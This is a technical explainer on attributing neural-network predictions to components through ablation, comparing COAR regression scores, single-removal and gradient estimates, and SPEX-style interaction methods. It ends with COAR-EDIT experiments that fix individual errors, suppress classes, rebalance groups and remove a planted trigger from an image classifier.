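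If every run ablates the same number of components, the data determine only the differences between the components' scores. For example, if a researcher always ablates exactly one of the two blocks, both margins are 3.5. Scores of 0 with an intercept of 3.5 fit these data perfectly, and so do scores of 2 with an intercept of 1.5. Similarly, when every set has 1,136 of ResNet-50's filters, adding any amount t to all the scores and subtracting 21,584 × t from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged.

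The solver then sets the overall level of the scores by some other rule. If it picks the smallest scores, for example, they average to zero, and some components can get negative scores even if all of them support the correct class. Anyone who wants to interpret the signs can avoid this by varying the size of the sets or including runs of the intact network. The problem does not affect tests that measure accuracy by correlation across sets of one size, as Shah and colleagues did for COAR.

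### Accuracy on new ablations

Shah and colleagues applied COAR to three image classifiers.

| Network | Dataset | Components | Share ablated | Ablated per run | Runs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | about 231 | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 1,136 | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | about 4,147 | 200,000 |

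They then drew new random sets, measured the real margins and calculated the correlation between real and predicted margins for each image. The new sets are essential because a regression with 22,720 adjustable scores can fit chance patterns in its own sample, and testing it on the same runs would overstate its accuracy.

The table gives the average correlation over test images. "Gradient estimate" is a cheap approximation to the single-removal score.

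| Network | Share ablated in test | COAR | Single-removal scores | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
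| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

COAR was the most accurate method in every row. Shah and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.11 for two further methods, neuron conductance and internal influence, which adapt a technique for making heat maps.

Single-removal scores did much better in the vision transformer than in ResNet-50. The effects of removing individual weight rows are apparently closer to additive in the transformer, at least when only one row in twenty is missing. That may be because a weight row is a smaller unit than a filter, or because the transformer withstands zeroing better.

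The scores predict less accurately when more components are ablated than during fitting. Shah and colleagues call this decline graceful, which is a fair description for CIFAR-10, where the correlation drops only from 0.74 to 0.68 as the ablated share rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The drop is larger in ResNet-50, from 0.65 to 0.48 as the share doubles.

COAR used more runs than single removal in these comparisons. On ResNet-50, it used 100,000, while scoring every filter by single removal takes 22,721. But Shah and colleagues also fitted COAR with 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than single removal needs, and it still beat single-removal scores, so its advantage does not come from extra computation alone. On CIFAR-10, COAR stayed ahead with a tenth of its runs, and using a fifth of them lowered its correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65.

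With 20,000 runs and 22,720 scores, many different sets of scores fit the data perfectly, so the least-squares solver again needs an extra rule to select one.

COAR also had an advantage because the sets of components removed in testing resembled those removed in fitting. Single-removal scores measure the effect of removing one filter from an otherwise intact network. They are exact for that case, so they should be harder to beat when only a few filters are removed.

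### What a correlation of 0.65 means

The squared correlation gives the share of variance explained by a straight-line fit to the predictions. For ResNet-50, COAR's correlation of 0.65 means that its predictions account for about 42 per cent of the variation in the margin across random ablations, compared with about 12 per cent for single-removal scores. When 10 per cent of the filters are removed, COAR's share falls to 23 per cent.

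The other 58 per cent comes from interactions between filters, which no linear function can capture, and from error in the fitted scores, which more runs would reduce. Measurement noise contributes almost nothing, because the same ablated network gives practically the same margin for the same image every time.

Correlation also ignores errors in the level and scale of the predictions. In the two-block example, the COAR predictions and the single-removal predictions both have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual margins, although COAR's squared error is 2.25 and single removal's is 9. The correlations are equal because each method gives the two blocks equal scores. A correlation of 0.65 therefore means that COAR is moderately good at predicting which random ablations do more damage to a prediction. It doesn't measure how close a predicted margin will be to the real one, or how often COAR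 correctly predicts that the answer will change. Those need separate measures, such as the average error and the share of predicted margins with the right sign.

The averages also combine images that vary in predictability. Shah and colleagues plot three images individually, with correlations of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.81, each a little above the average for its network.

A more serious limit is that testing on random sets can miss large errors. Suppose two filters in ResNet-50 back each other up exactly as the two blocks do. With 5 per cent of the filters ablated, any given pair is missing together in only about 250 of 100,000 runs. By the formula above, each filter's score would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.65. COAR would then predict a loss of 1.3 from ablating both, but the real loss is 4. This error would hardly lower the average correlation, because the two filters are rarely ablated together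 in the test sets too.

COAR's advantage over single-removal scores thus probably comes from interactions that are spread over many components and so show up in every random set. A researcher who suspects that one particular component backs up another still has to ablate the two together.

### Other networks, ablations and outputs

Shah and colleagues repeated the test in several other settings. On CIFAR-10's training images and six corrupted versions of its test set, average correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the share of components ablated. Scores for a ResNet-50 retrained for other tasks and for a CLIP classifier were also predictive. For CLIP, the correlation was close to 0.7 with 3 per cent of the components ablated.

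A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.65, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer reached 0.85. The higher figure makes sense because the second network's logits are exact sums of its neurons' contributions, with no later layers in which interactions could arise.

Even there the margin can be non-linear, because it depends on whichever wrong class has the highest logit. If the logits are 5 for beagle, 3 for fox and 2.5 for cat, the margin is 2. Ablating a neuron that adds 1 to the fox logit raises the margin by only 0.5, because cat then becomes the highest wrong class. Ablating one that adds 1 to the cat logit changes nothing. Ablating both raises the margin by 1, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, even though each logit is additive.

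Halving the ablated filters' outputs in ResNet-18, instead of zeroing them, gave Shah and colleagues more accurate predictions over a wider range of ablated shares. The average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1 and 40 per cent. Halving keeps the network closer to its normal state, where a linear approximation is more accurate.

The method also works with outputs other than the margin for one label, including the chest X-ray logit. For GPT-2 on short children's stories, Shah and colleagues averaged the margin over each story's words and word fragments. They fitted the scores with 2.5 per cent of the model's 64,512 weight rows ablated. The scores' correlation with the real margins was 0.89 with 1 per cent of the rows ablated, 0.85 with 2.5 per cent and 0.83 with 5 per cent. Averaging over many predictions in each story may have smoothed out some of the interactions. For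 Phi-2, a larger language model answering yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.66 at the two smaller shares and 0.58 at 5 per cent.

### Good predictions and the network's computation

Shah and colleagues aim to build a proxy for how a network behaves on a particular image. They contrast this with research on what a specific component does, or which components together carry out a task. A COAR score measures how much the predicted margin depends on a filter. Like any component score, it does not show what the filter responded to or which later layers used its output.

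The scores can suggest what to investigate further. Shah and colleagues picked random filters from ResNet-50 and collected the images with the highest scores for each one. For some filters, the images shared a clear theme, such as purple flowers, watch faces or glass-shaped objects. For others, the images had little in common, so those filters' scores do not correspond to a single concept.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same scores. In the comparison of redundant, independent and complementary blocks, a regression on all four subsets of each pair gives every block a score of 2. The fit is perfect for the independent pair and off by 0.75 on every subset for the other two pairs. Without these errors, a reader cannot tell from the scores which pairs interact.

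An accurate prediction also doesn't show that a component's content mattered. The margins used to fit COAR reflect any damage from the ablation method itself, such as the constant that a zeroed filter can leave after batch normalisation. A filter with a high COAR score could be like block L2B4 in MambaVision, where any equally large disturbance does the same harm.

### Component models with interactions

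Since the linear form is the obvious weakness, Shah and colleagues suggested trying non-linear component models such as decision trees. For two blocks, one extra term is enough:

margin = 3.5 × x₁ + 3.5 × x₂ − 3 × x₁ × x₂

This formula gives all four margins exactly. Its last coefficient is −3, the interaction with its sign reversed, because the interaction measures extra loss and the formula gives the remaining margin. The same approach fails for ResNet-50 because its 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, and a hundred thousand runs cannot determine that many coefficients without further assumptions. Larger groups of filters would add many more coefficients.

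Samy Mammeri and Christian Gagné proposed a way around this at a 2025 workshop. According to Mila's page on Mammeri, they replace COAR's linear regression with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), a small network that learns a separate curve for each of its connections. They fit it to the ablation results for one image, approximate it by a formula and differentiate the formula with respect to several components at once. For the two-block formula, differentiating with respect to both switches gives −3, the interaction coefficient. In preliminary results on standard image classifiers, their method predicts more accurately than the linear one, but these results do not establish how far the gain extends to networks with tens of thousands of components.

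In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Despite the title, they changed the network's inputs rather than its components. For each jet, they fitted a KAN to the network's responses to 50,000 small random changes in the particles' measured properties, then tested it on 10,000 new changes.

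For a standard transformer with one block, the KAN accounted for nearly all the variance in the responses. With eight blocks, the median share explained fell to 85–88 per cent, depending on the type of jet, and the mean was 73–78 per cent. For the Particle Transformer, a specialised design, the median was still at least 99 per cent with eight blocks.

These figures are far above COAR's 42 per cent, but the task was much easier. Each jet had at most 32 particles, and the changes were small, whereas COAR switches off more than a thousand filters completely. Laatu and colleagues report no results for a linear fit to the same data, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depended on modelling interactions. The decline from one block to eight in the standard transformer suggests that a flexible function can also become less accurate as a network gets deeper.

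COAR draws its sets of ablations at random for simplicity, but Shah and colleagues note that choosing them better might require fewer runs. An article on AIhub describes SPEX, which selects ablations so that each measurement combines many candidate interactions, then separates them using decoding techniques from signal processing. This works when only a few interactions matter.

A later version, ProxySPEX, adds the assumption that an important interaction among several parts usually comes with important interactions among fewer of them. It matches SPEX's performance with about a tenth as many ablations. The ProxySPEX paper lists component attribution among the method's uses, alongside attribution to input features and training data. For an image classifier, the reduction in ablations would depend on whether the interactions among its filters are few and nested in this way. A researcher can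 check this with the test on unseen ablations that Shah and colleagues used for COAR.

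## Why attribution gets harder in larger networks, and cheaper estimates

A researcher can ablate every possible combination of 12 blocks but not of 22,720 filters, for which COAR used 100,000 runs to get only moderately accurate predictions. A larger network has more components to ablate, each component tends to have a smaller effect on its own, and more of the total effect may come from interactions. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

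### The number of ablations

Twelve blocks form 66 pairs and 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Kousar and Zia took two minutes per ablation with MambaVision-T. At that speed, running 50,000 images for every subset would take just under six days. The filters of a ResNet-50 form about 258 million pairs, and the number of their subsets has 6,840 digits.

COAR does not need to try every subset of components, but the compute it needs still grows with the number of components. Each run takes one forward pass per image. The table converts Shah and colleagues' settings into runs per fitted score.

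| Network | Components | Forward passes per image | Runs per fitted score | Pairs of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 22 | 2.7 million |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 258 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 | 3.4 billion |

The number of runs doubles from each network to the next, but the number of components grows faster, so each score is estimated from less data. Keeping the ResNet-18's ratio of runs to components would have taken about 490,000 runs for the ResNet-50 and 1.8 million for the transformer.

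### Smaller single effects

Ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points in the smallest MambaVision and 0.11 points in the largest. On a test set of 5,000 images, a drop of 0.11 points means five or six fewer correct answers, a difference that chance changes in other answers could easily hide.

Redundancy is one reason for smaller effects in larger networks, since other components can replace what an ablated one supplied. But effects would also shrink if a larger network spread the same total over more parts. In Zhang, Bengio and Singer's ImageNet networks, resetting one block to its untrained weights raised the error rate by an average of 3.80 points over 12 blocks in a ResNet-50 and 0.68 points over 46 blocks in a ResNet-152. Spreading the ResNet-50's total over 46 blocks would give 0.99 points each, which could explain most of the drop without extra redundancy.

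Differences in training make other comparisons hard to interpret. DINOv2-Giant tolerates missing blocks far better than ViT-Base, but so does DeiT-Base, which is no larger than ViT-Base, so the gap is poor evidence about the effect of size. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, larger networks were less sensitive to removals, but training on more images increased sensitivity. Comparing a small network with a large one trained on more data therefore mixes the two effects. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes on the same data with the same recipe, and repeating each training run.

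### The share due to interactions

Shah and colleagues ablated 1,136 filters in each ResNet-50 run, and these form about 645,000 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of filters, so interactions between filters could outweigh their single effects in a large network unless most interactions are tiny or cancel out.

COAR's reported correlations allow a rough estimate of how much interactions matter. Let L be the share of the variation in the margin that the best possible linear scores would explain. The remaining share, 1 − L, comes from interactions. Fitting n scores to m runs also adds error to the predictions, and a standard approximation for least squares puts the variance of this error at (1 − L) × n / (m − n). The correlation r between predicted and real margins should then satisfy

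r² = L² / (L + (1 − L) × n / (m − n))

Solving this for L gives the last two columns.

| Network | Share ablated | Reported correlation | Estimate with unlimited runs | Estimated share due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 27% |

The estimates are approximate because the formula treats interactions as random noise and assumes plain least squares. For a ResNet-18 with a fifth of the runs, the formula predicts that the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Shah and colleagues measured.

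By this estimate, interactions matter about as much in the ResNet-50 as in the ResNet-18, which has a tenth as many filters. They matter least in the transformer, which has the most components. The networks also differ in design, data and the share of components ablated, so size may still have an effect. MambaVision doesn't show a steady trend with size either, since the extra damage from removing all its attention blocks together was proportionally smallest in the medium-sized version.

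There is a case against adding up single scores even without such a trend. *OrthoReg* (2020), a paper on removing filters to shrink networks, criticises existing methods for treating filters as independent when the features within a layer are highly correlated. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that when heads were ablated one at a time, the effect was spread over many heads, so it ablates 75 per cent of the heads in each run. When runs ablated more than half of the heads, the method needed fewer heads to reproduce the model's behaviour than when they ablated a smaller share.

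### Coarser units and fewer runs

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to score larger units. For the language model Phi-2, Shah and colleagues grouped the weight rows in tens, which left 55,552 components, so 100,000 runs gave 1.8 runs per score. Scoring single rows would have left fewer than one run for every five scores.

Rows with opposite effects can cancel out within a group, so scoring the groups first and then examining the rows in only the high-scoring ones could miss important rows.

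Using fewer runs is the other obvious way to save compute, but it makes individual scores less accurate than the correlation suggests. By the approximation above, fitting the ResNet-18's scores with a fifth of the runs makes the error in each score about 2.5 times as large. Much of this error averages out when hundreds of scores are added, but it remains in a ranking of single filters. Identifying the ten most important filters therefore takes more runs than predicting the effects of joint ablations.

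Researchers who want a useful set of components to remove can search for one directly instead of scoring each component. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* searches for a set of harmful heads among the 144 in a CLIP image encoder. It uses either a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best sets found so far, or backpropagation, the gradient computation used in training. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best of the 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

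### Reusing the unchanged part of a forward pass

Ablating a block doesn't change the outputs of earlier blocks, so a researcher can store each block's output from the intact run and restart the computation at the ablated block. This gives exactly the same result as a full pass through the ablated network.

In a network with 12 blocks that take equal time to compute, removing each block in turn normally means computing the other 11, or 132 blocks in total. With stored outputs, only the later blocks need computing, which reduces the total to 11 + 10 + … + 0 = 66. Stored outputs save a larger share of the computation when removing single filters from a ResNet-50, because about 81 per cent of its filters are in the last two of its four stages. If its 16 blocks each take about the same time, scoring every filter takes about 36 per cent as long as it would with full passes.

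This saving almost disappears for random joint ablations. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has 64 filters, so when 5 per cent of all filters are removed, the chance that this layer is intact is about 0.95⁶⁴, or 4 per cent. So nearly every run must start from the first layer. Storing the outputs also takes a lot of memory when there are many images.

### Gradient estimates of single-removal scores

A gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradients for all the weights at once. Multiplying each weight by its gradient estimates what would happen if that weight fell to zero, so the estimate for a whole filter is

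estimated score = Σ_i w_i × (∂margin/∂w_i)

where the sum runs over the filter's weights. A filter with weights 2 and −1 and gradients 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This method, gradient times parameter, scores all 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 for about the cost of a few forward passes, where measured single-removal scores take 22,721.

Attribution patching applies the same idea to a component's output. If the output is a and its replacement is a′, the estimated score is the gradient with respect to a, multiplied by a − a′. The method can therefore estimate mean or resample ablation as well as zeroing. According to *RelP* (2025), it takes two forward passes, the second of which supplies the replacement outputs, and one backward pass.

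Some early results on image classifiers were encouraging. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) ablated, one at a time, the ten filters that each of several methods scored highest on an image. Gradient times output correlated with the measured effects at 0.92, compared with 0.79 for neuron conductance, a heat-map technique adapted to neurons, and 0.07 for the filter's output alone. The paper warns that gradient times output resembles the ablation score by construction. The test also covers only filters that each method had already picked.

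*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to decide which filters to delete permanently. The method puts an imaginary switch, set to 1, after each channel's batch normalisation. The gradient with respect to the switch estimates the effect of turning the channel off. In ImageNet networks, these estimates had a rank correlation above 93 per cent with a measured estimate of importance.

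A method can rank filters well by average importance and still be unreliable for one image. This result is therefore compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that gradient times parameter predicted joint ablations in a ResNet-50 with a correlation of only 0.17, half that of single-removal scores. Molchanov and colleagues tested something easier. They estimated the effects of removing single filters on the training loss, averaged over many images, and squared them, which removes the distinction between filters that help and filters that harm.

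Where the zero is applied may matter too. Suppose batch normalisation adds 2.5 to a filter's result and a ReLU follows. At a position where the result is −4, the ReLU receives −1.5 and outputs 0. A slight change in the weights doesn't alter that output, so the gradient there is zero. But setting the weights to zero, as Shah and colleagues do, makes the result 0 and raises the ReLU's output to 2.5, a change the gradient doesn't reflect. Molchanov and colleagues' switch comes after normalisation, so turning it off removes the added 2.5 as well.

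Gradient-based estimates also work poorly for coarse units. Molchanov and colleagues report that summing weight times gradient over a large set of weights, then squaring the total, gave estimates with very low correlation to measured importance. Average gradients are close to zero at the end of training, so the sum can be tiny even for a set whose removal would ruin the network. They also found that a filter's importance changes as other filters are removed, so they usually removed only about 2 per cent of the original filters before estimating importance again.

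### Saturation

A gradient describes a small change, while an ablation is often a large one. Suppose the margin rises with a component's output a until it reaches 4 and then stays there:

margin = min(a, 4)

| Output a | Margin | Gradient | Predicted loss from zeroing | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At a = 10, the gradient estimate is zero, although the whole margin depends on the component. The opposite error occurs if the margin is zero until a reaches 8 and rises from there. At a = 10, the gradient is then 1 and the predicted drop in the margin is 10, but the actual drop is 2.

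Integrated gradients, a technique first developed for heat maps, averages the gradient along a path from a component's intact output to its ablated one. In the first example, the gradient is 1 for the four tenths of the path below a = 4 and 0 for the rest. The average is therefore 0.4, which gives the correct loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. This method needs several backward passes for each component, instead of one for all of them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer passes. It moves the network's input in steps between an altered version and the original, so every connection between components shares the same few passes. But this changes all the components together, which is a different intervention from ablating one.

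### Correcting the gradient

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term to the estimate. If δ is the change in a component's output, then

effect ≈ gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

where the curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes in the direction of δ. One extra backward pass computes it. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score, so a researcher can screen every component with the gradient and correct only the suspicious ones. In GPT-2, correcting the flagged components gave 97 per cent of the improvement for 28 per cent of the cost of correcting everything.

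They compared the estimates with measured effects in language models of 124 million to 9 billion weights. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects. "Five steps" divides the change δ into five parts and corrects each one. In the names task, the model has to identify which of two people received something.

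| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The gradient's error depended much more on the task than on the size of the model. The remedies do need more computation in larger models, since integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 days of processor time per task in a model with 8 billion weights. One correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on names, where the changes were too large for the formula. On facts, the error was still about half the range even with five steps.

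A single curvature correction would do little for a ResNet. Every step after a filter is linear or, like a ReLU, piecewise linear. The margin is therefore a piecewise linear function of the filter's output, as min(a, 4) is of a, and its curvature is zero almost everywhere. Vision transformers contain smooth steps, such as the softmax in attention, so the correction could help more there.

Estimates still need to be checked against real ablations in each new network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with measured patching in two models that control robots from images and instructions. In one model, the correlation between the two was 0.089, not significantly different from zero.

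*RelP* replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another heat-map technique. Like Zhang and Wang's correction, it was designed for language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by optimisation and includes a trial on a ViT-B/16 image classifier, but the trial scored the patches of a single picture, not the network's components.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

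Even perfect single-removal scores would leave out interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for the important interactions directly. Let s be +1 for an intact component and −1 for an ablated one. The two redundant blocks with margins of 4, 3.5, 3.5 and 0 then fit the formula

margin = 2.75 + s₁ + s₂ − 0.75 × s₁ × s₂

Every function of n such switches has a formula of this kind, called its Fourier expansion, with one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few components.

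SPEX uses ablations selected so that each calculation returns the sum of many coefficients. If one coefficient dominates a sum, switching the state of a chosen group of components in every ablation either reverses the sum's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which components belong to that coefficient. Repeating this with different groups identifies those components. The groups come from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver repair a damaged message. For 100 components and interactions of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs.

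Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, saved runs by using decision trees instead of a code:

1. Ablate random subsets and record the outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a Fourier expansion and keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two tests on input features.
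4. Refit those coefficients by regression if this improves predictions on held-out data.

A decision tree splits on one component at a time, so it finds an interaction most easily when some of the components involved also matter alone or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in a text classifier and in CLIP. When they dropped one component from an important interaction, the smaller group was also important more than 80 per cent of the time.

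Redundancy fits the pattern well. If any one of three blocks is enough to keep the margin at 4, the coefficients for each block, each pair and the triple all have the same size, 0.5. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when a large group matters but its smaller subgroups do not.

Their test on network components used attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three consecutive layers (96 heads) at a time, zeroing random subsets of heads 5,000 times and rescaling the remaining heads' output to compensate. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions, then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. It was more accurate than models reduced with a linear fit or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying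 interactions at scale for LLMs*, add that heads in the early layers contributed largely independently, while interactions, mostly within a single layer, became more important in later layers.

The test used 52 runs per head, many more than COAR used per filter. It could not detect interactions between distant layers because it never ablated them together. Its output was also an average over questions, not a single prediction. The ProxySPEX paper includes image models elsewhere, but there it scores training images and input patches.

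Applying ProxySPEX to the filters of a ResNet-50 would be difficult. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n runs for n parts in their tests on inputs. For 22,720 filters, this means between 660,000 and 2.6 million runs. Their random subsets also leave out half the parts on average, and removing just 15 per cent of a ResNet's filters already damages it badly. The 144 heads of a base vision transformer are a more realistic target. The same rule gives at most 8,300 runs for all of them, or about 1,500 for the 36 heads in three consecutive layers.

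## Editing a classifier by deleting the components an attribution names

If a few components push a prediction towards the wrong class, deleting them might correct it. Shah and colleagues tested this with COAR-EDIT, which uses COAR scores to choose components and then permanently ablates them without retraining. An edit should change the predictions for a group of target images and leave those for a group of reference images unchanged. Depth pruning also deletes parts of a trained network, but it does so to make the network faster and tries to preserve every prediction.

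Shah and colleagues express this as two limits on the average size of the change in the margin. It must be at most a small number ε over the reference images and at least a larger number δ over the targets. They use the scores to propose a set of components that meets both limits.

### How COAR-EDIT picks components

1. Collect a few target images and a few reference images.
2. Fit COAR scores for each image by regression on random joint ablations.
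3. For each component, compare its average score on the targets with its average score on the reference images, using the t-statistic below.
4. To raise the targets' margins, ablate the k components with the most negative values. To lower them, ablate the k most positive.
5. Choose k by checking the edited network on held-out images.

The t-statistic for component c is

τ(c) = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ²_T / n_T + σ²_R / n_R)

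where μ_T and σ²_T are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the n_T target images, and μ_R, σ²_R and n_R are the same for the reference images. The table shows three invented filters scored on 10 targets and 50 reference images. The variances are 0.04 and 0.05, so the bottom of the fraction is √(0.004 + 0.001), or about 0.07.

| Filter | Mean score, targets | Mean score, reference | τ |
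|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.30 | 0.00 | −4.2 |
| b | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.0 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.30 | −4.2 |

Filter a is the kind of filter the procedure is meant to find. Ablating it should raise the targets' margins by 0.30 on average and leave the reference images unchanged. Filter b works against the correct class everywhere, so ablating it would change both groups, and ranking by τ does not select it. Filter c has the same τ as filter a, but ablating it would lower the reference margins by 0.30 without helping the targets. Because τ measures only the difference between the groups, both groups have to be checked in step 5.

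A large τ is also not proof of a real difference. Among 22,720 filters, one or two would have a τ above 4 or below −4 by chance alone, and more would with only ten targets. Shah and colleagues use τ only to rank the components.

The method is described as sample-efficient because it needs few images, but computing the scores for one edit of a ResNet-50 takes 6 million forward passes (100,000 for each of 60 images). That is nearly five times as many as one pass through ImageNet's training set requires.

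### Results of the edits

Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on two datasets. Accuracies are percentages.

| Aim | Network | Ablated | Accuracy on the targets | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one image | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 filters | wrong to right | average margin unchanged |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8 filters | 66 to 20 | overall accuracy preserved |
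| Help the worst group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 filters | 64 to 83 | average accuracy no lower |
| Help the worst group, CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 filters | 47 to 85 | test accuracy down by 5 |
| Undo a planted backdoor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 filters | 37 to 84 | at most 1 point without the trigger |
| Resist pasted text | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 weight rows | 51 to 89 | accuracy without text maintained |

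### A single image and a single class

The first experiment targets a single image that the ResNet-50 misclassifies and uses 50 random ImageNet images as references. A single image has no variance, so τ reduces to the difference between its score and the reference average, divided by the standard error of that average. In the main example, the network labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters corrected the prediction.

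The average margin hardly changed, but rises and falls in individual margins can cancel out in an average. The margins that changed most, in either direction, were for images that resembled the target, such as those of pen-like objects, and the margins for images that looked nothing like it changed least. The definition of a successful edit uses the size of each change, regardless of direction, so it would count these shifts.

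Shah and colleagues then made a separate edit for every image in the validation set that the network got wrong, and each edit corrected its image. The median loss of accuracy was at most 0.2 per cent, which they treat as leaving overall performance intact. On 50,000 images, however, 0.2 percentage points is 100 answers, so a typical edit may lose up to 100 right answers to correct one image. The experiment shows that a prediction can depend on a handful of filters, but it is not a practical way to repair a classifier. Ablating the filters with the highest τ instead turned right answers into wrong ones.

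Shah and colleagues report that most of the ablated filters came from the network's last few layers. For example, more than 25 per cent came from the final convolutions of the last stage's three blocks. That figure alone is weak evidence of a preference for those three layers, because they hold 27 per cent of the network's filters (6,144 of 22,720).

The edit to make the network forget chain-link fences used 10 images of fences as targets and 50 random images for reference. Ablating eight filters was enough to cut accuracy on the class from 66 to 20 per cent, or from 33 to 10 of its 50 validation images. No other class lost much accuracy, and the edit had the same effect on sketches and on images with altered settings or colours. Separate edits for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers, each ablating 15 filters, also greatly lowered accuracy on those classes.

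"Forgetting" may be too strong a word, because a new classification head might recover chain-link fences. ViT-Base looked ruined without four of its blocks until Viespoli and Nanni trained new heads on its output. Damage can also be confined to one class without using COAR. Bau and colleagues chose their 20 ski-resort units by the effect of removing each one alone.

### Groups that the training data under-represents

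Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear on water, so a network can do well by relying on the background. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset that classified 87 per cent of images correctly overall but only 64 per cent of those showing waterbirds on land. They used 10 images of waterbirds on land as targets and 10 images from the other groups for reference. Ablating 210 filters raised accuracy for the worst group to 83 per cent without lowering average accuracy.

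The task was to tell whether the person in a CelebA celebrity photograph has blond hair. Few blond people in the training images are men, and the network classified only 47 per cent of blond men as blond. Ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-classified group to 85 per cent. It also lowered overall test accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent, which more than doubled the error rate.

Average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 84 to 90 per cent, a gain of 24 points summed over the groups. Blond men alone gained at least 38 points, so the other three groups together lost at least 14. This may be a good trade if the aim is to treat the groups evenly, but the edit shifted some errors from blond men to the other groups.

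Shah and colleagues compare their gains with those of specialised training methods and note that COAR-EDIT does not need group labels for the whole training set. It does need them for the target and reference images, and for the validation set, because the researchers chose the number of filters by tracking the worst group's accuracy on that set.

### A planted backdoor and pasted text

A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker hides in the training data to control the network later. Shah and colleagues put a small blue square in the corner of half the airplane images in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered data. The network classified 89 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 37 per cent when they added the square, because it classified the marked images as airplanes.

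They then took ten images, using the versions with the square as targets and the versions without it as references. Each pair differs only in the square, so a filter whose score changes between the versions is probably responding to it. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on marked images to 84 per cent. It also raised the correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of each image from 0.41 to 0.92, so the edited network mostly ignores the square. Heat maps for the ablated filters highlighted the square.

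The paired images make this a favourable case. Someone who has the trigger can produce as many pairs as they like, but a defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. The experiment shows that the network's response to a known trigger depends on few filters, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unknown trigger.

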